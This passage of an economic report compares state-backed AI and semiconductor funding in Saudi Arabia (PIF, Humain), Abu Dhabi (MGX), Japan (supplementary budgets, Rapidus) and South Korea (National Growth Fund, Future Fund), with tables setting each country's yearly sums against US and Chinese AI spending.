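Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, has a similar problem. It managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2025 (Arab News, *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn*, 2026). Its accounts show a higher figure, $1.21 trillion in total assets (Arab News, *PIF assets rise 5% to $1.21tn, net profit more than doubles*, 2026), probably because they include all the assets of the banks and other companies it controls. Most of its investments are in Saudi Arabia. In September 2025 it held about $19 billion, or 2% of what it managed, in US-listed shares, which it could sell quickly. Its net profit in 2025 was $17 billion.

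### Abu Dhabi's MGX

Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up the AI investor MGX in March 2024. MGX's founding partners were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. About six months after it was set up, MGX joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership to invest up to $100 billion in data centres and their energy supply, and soon afterwards it bought shares in OpenAI (Trends MENA).

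Between January and May 2026, MGX took part in four of the largest AI fundraising rounds ever, which raised a total of $237 billion for xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, based on the figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX's own share was much smaller. It plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 金融界's *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资* (2026), so a full year's budget would have covered only about 4% of the total.

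On 1 July MGX said it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, $4 billion more than its target. As with China's state funds, these were commitments that investors pay in over time, and at $10 billion a year they would last about five years. Many of the investors came from outside Abu Dhabi, which was a first for MGX, according to Dina (2026) in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. In September Abu Dhabi's financial centre reported more than $100 billion of "AI-focused capital", about half of it MGX's. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, noted that the centre called the money "deployed" in one part of its announcement and "held" in another, so some of it may not have been invested yet.

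MGX may also be unable to draw quickly on its most successful investment, a stake in Anthropic. After Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. That is twice MGX's planned yearly spending, but it would have to sell shares to use the money, and early investors usually have to wait months after a listing to sell. The stake also gives Abu Dhabi no claim on Anthropic's chips.

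### Humain and Saudi Arabia's tighter budget

PIF launched an AI company, Humain, on 12 May 2025. The next day, during a visit by President Trump, Humain announced an order for 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The US government approved exports of up to 35,000 such chips each to Humain and G42 on 19 November, 190 days after that announcement.

Humain plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that all the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 0.47 gigawatts in early 2026. At a rough industry figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, the plan would cost about $95 billion.

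The money found so far is much less than that. The state oil company Aramco completed a $2.6 billion deal for 49% of Humain around the end of October 2026, a year after a preliminary agreement (Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026)). Humain then signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, the Saudi infrastructure fund (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). It also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. The three sums together come to 6% of the $95 billion, though American partners may pay for some of the chips.

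Humain also wants to sell shares to the public by 2029. Hancock quoted an adviser who said PIF had told its companies to draw less money from the state. Although a crown prince can approve a project in a day, his companies still need customers, permits and contracts. Another Humain project, a data-centre business with the telecom company stc, has been delayed by such requirements. The two companies signed a memorandum in December 2025 and had to extend it six months later to complete regulatory and commercial requirements, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain, stc extend MoU for Saudi AI data center venture* (2026).

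### Oil, the Iran war and American export licences

The 2026 war with Iran pushed Gulf incomes up by raising the price of oil, and down by cutting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the usual route for most of the region's exports. Saudi Arabia and the UAE each have a pipeline that avoids the strait, so they could still sell some of their oil. The war also put data centres at risk. In its first days, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

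Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE seems to have cut its AI plans because of the war. MGX beat its fundraising target four months after the fighting began, and Humain said in September that its construction schedule had not changed. Saudi finances were already tight in late 2025, when the government expected a deficit of about $65 billion for the year, more than 5% of GDP. Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of roughly $90 a barrel to balance its budget, while the UAE needed about $50. This budget pressure probably explains more of Humain's search for outside money than the war does.

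American export rules limit the UAE and Saudi Arabia more directly. At about $40,000 each, 35,000 of the chips approved in November 2025 would cost $1.4 billion, a seventh of what MGX plans to invest in a year. The United States has since eased the rules for the UAE, and G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, but Saudi Arabia does not have the same status.

G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies so that it can keep its access after 2027. Mohammed Soliman, an adviser at McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. The US government can therefore influence who owns these companies as well as how many chips they get. In an American AI emergency it could stop the exports, and the Gulf states could not quickly replace the chips, however much oil money they spent.

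### Japan's extra budgets

The Gulf fund Mubadala was considering spending 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) on data centres in Japan, according to 金融界's *韩国主权财富基金入局科技竞赛 万亿韩元瞄准AI、机器人等战略产业* (2026). That is about 70% of what the Japanese government plans to spend each year on AI and chips.

Japan's fiscal year starts in April, but almost every autumn or winter the cabinet also proposes a supplementary budget. The Diet, Japan's parliament, normally passes it within weeks. In 2025, Sanae Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October, her cabinet approved an 18.3 trillion yen supplementary budget on 28 November, and the Diet passed it on 16 December, 56 days after she took office. The budget equalled nearly 3% of GDP, and new bonds funded 11.7 trillion yen of it.

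Three supplementary budgets between 2021 and 2023 provided most of Japan's 3.9 trillion yen in public support for chips. The Diet often puts such money into funds that last several years, so officials can choose projects later without another vote. It approved money for chip factories on 20 December 2021, and 179 days later the government approved up to 476 billion yen for a TSMC plant in Kumamoto. TSMC waited more than four times as long for its final award under the American CHIPS Act.

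In November 2024 the Japanese government announced a framework of more than 10 trillion yen ($63 billion) for AI and chips up to fiscal 2030. About 6 trillion is for subsidies and research, and at least 4 trillion is for investment and loan guarantees. Companies can use the framework to judge how much support to expect, but the Diet still has to provide the money. For fiscal 2026 the government moved much of the funding, about 1.2 trillion yen, into the regular budget because companies building factories wanted steadier support. American appropriators also worried that paying for missiles with a single large bill would make funding unsteady.

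The largest commitment is to Rapidus, a company founded in August 2022 to bring production of the most advanced type of chip to Japan. The government promised its first 70 billion yen three months later. By spring 2025 it had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, while the company's eight founding firms had put in 7.3 billion. Private firms added roughly 170 billion yen in early 2026. The government plans to bring its total to 2.9 trillion yen ($18 billion) by fiscal 2027, when Rapidus aims to start mass production.

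Rapidus made working test transistors in July 2025, but it has never produced chips in volume and needs large customers who would otherwise go to TSMC. If it fails, Japan will have lost a lot of money on one company, but success would give the country a domestic supply of advanced chips, which Gulf money can't buy at present.

### How lenders reacted in Japan

Japan's government debt is more than twice its GDP. For years the debt cost little to service because the Bank of Japan kept interest rates near zero and bought about half of the government's bonds. The ten-year yield rose from about 1.1% at the start of 2025 to 2.1% at the end.

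On 19 January 2026 Takaichi called an election and promised to suspend the sales tax on food for two years, without explaining clearly how she would replace the lost revenue of about 5 trillion yen a year. The next day the 30-year yield rose by more than 0.25 percentage points, the 40-year yield passed 4% for the first time and the ten-year yield reached almost 2.4%. Under CBO's rule for US debt, borrowing the full 10 trillion yen would raise yields by only 0.03 percentage points. As in Britain in 2022, lenders seem to have reacted more to the lack of clear funding than to the size of the promise. Yields fell back over the next few days, and the Bank of Japan, unlike the Bank of England in 2022, did not have to step in.

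Spending was only one cause of the longer rise in yields. The Bank of Japan was also raising interest rates and buying fewer bonds, and life insurers wanted fewer bonds with very long maturities. The AI framework is too small to have contributed much. If Japan borrowed all 10 trillion yen at 2.3% instead of 1.1%, it would pay an extra 120 billion yen a year. The same increase on all its bonds would eventually cost about 13 trillion yen a year, more than the entire framework. Japan therefore has good reason to avoid alarming lenders, even with a programme it could easily afford.

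### South Korea's National Growth Fund

South Korea's government proposed a fund for strategic industries at the state-owned Korea Development Bank in March 2025. The National Assembly passed the necessary law on 27 August, as Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established at Korea Development Bank* reported. The Assembly also raised the limit on the bank's capital from 30 trillion to 45 trillion won. On 10 September the government of Lee Jae Myung, who had become president in June, presented a larger plan, worth 150 trillion won ($113 billion) over five years.

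Half of the National Growth Fund comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). The fund plans to put 50 trillion won into infrastructure, 50 trillion into cheap loans and 50 trillion into shares, mostly through other funds. One committee examines each investment and a second approves it. Parliament still has some control, because the government needs its consent to guarantee debt.

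To attract private money, South Korea's government put in 1 trillion won that takes losses first (Financial Services Commission, *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion*, 2025). Regulators also promised not to punish banks for bad investments made alongside the fund unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence (Financial News, 2026). In 2009, Chinese loan officers had to guess that they would get such protection. The protection speeds up lending in both countries, but it also gives bankers less reason to turn down weak projects.

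The fund opened on 11 December 2025 and approved its first project, an offshore wind farm, in January. On 26 February, 183 days after the parliamentary vote, it approved a 2.5 trillion won loan package for a Samsung chip plant (Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected* (2026)). The commission said the loans would let Samsung open the plant in 2028 instead of around 2030. This claim is hard to verify because Samsung was paying most of the cost itself and booming demand for memory chips already gave it a strong reason to build quickly.

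By 26 November the fund had approved 28.3 trillion won, 94% of its target for 2026, according to 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. The largest of the latest approvals shows what such totals include. Hyundai is setting up a company to buy about 20,000 AI chips, at a cost of 2.2 trillion won:

| Source | Billion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed fund, loan | 1,000 | 45% |
| State-backed fund, shares | 216 | 10% |
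| Private lenders | 763 | 35% |
| Hyundai companies | 225 | 10% |

The announced "support" of 2.2 trillion won therefore includes Hyundai's own money, and only 55% of it comes from the state-backed fund.

South Korea's Public Growth Fund also approves money much faster than it pays it out. The Korea Development Bank expected to pay out 13.5 trillion won in 2027 on projects approved in 2026 and 2027 (류, *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*, 2026). Approvals over those two years should reach about 70 trillion won. The government nevertheless decided to enlarge the fund to 200 trillion won. There were growing calls to settle its investment rules first (이데일리, *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상*, 2026). AI-related companies had received over 8 trillion won by the end of November (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*, 2026).

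On 2 December 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed a budget that creates a Future Fund with about 201.5 trillion won ($152 billion), roughly 7% of GDP, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The money comes from extra tax revenue during the chip boom. The government had proposed the fund only three months earlier, so a democracy can set aside a very large sum quickly when it doesn't have to borrow. The fund is for long-term investment in general, and nobody has said how much will go to AI.

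### Large shares of small economies

The four countries' yearly commitments are hard to compare because each government counts different things. The last column compares them with the roughly $940 billion that American data-centre investors and Chinese AI companies were expected to spend in 2026.

| Country and measure | Yearly sum | Share of its GDP | Compared with $940 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
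| UAE: MGX's planned maximum | $10 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's two completed deals of late 2026 | $3.3 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Japan: AI and chip framework, spread over seven years | $9 billion | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| South Korea: growth fund's support for AI companies, January to November 2026 | $6 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| South Korea: all the growth fund's approvals by 26 November | $21 billion | 1.0% | 2.3% |

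The UAE commits about nine times as large a share of its GDP as Japan, although the two sums are almost the same. The UAE's 1.8% of GDP comes to $10 billion a year, which American firms invest in data centres in less than five days. The same share of American GDP would be about $560 billion a year. Some of the UAE's $10 billion comes from MGX's foreign investors, and much of it buys shares in American AI companies, which then spend it on data centres already counted in the American total. The Saudi figure is also uncertain, because part of the Aramco deal may only have moved money between state owners.

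Even counting everything the growth fund has approved, the four countries' commitments come to about $44 billion, less than 5% of the American and Chinese total. The $152 billion Future Fund could change this if South Korea spent it quickly on AI, since it is larger than the amount Chinese AI companies were expected to invest in 2026. But the chip boom that paid for the fund depends on other people's AI spending. If that spending collapsed, South Korea's tax revenue would fall just as its own AI companies needed help, and it would have to rely on what it had already saved. Abu Dhabi would be better placed to buy when others had to sell, because its oil income depends much less on AI.
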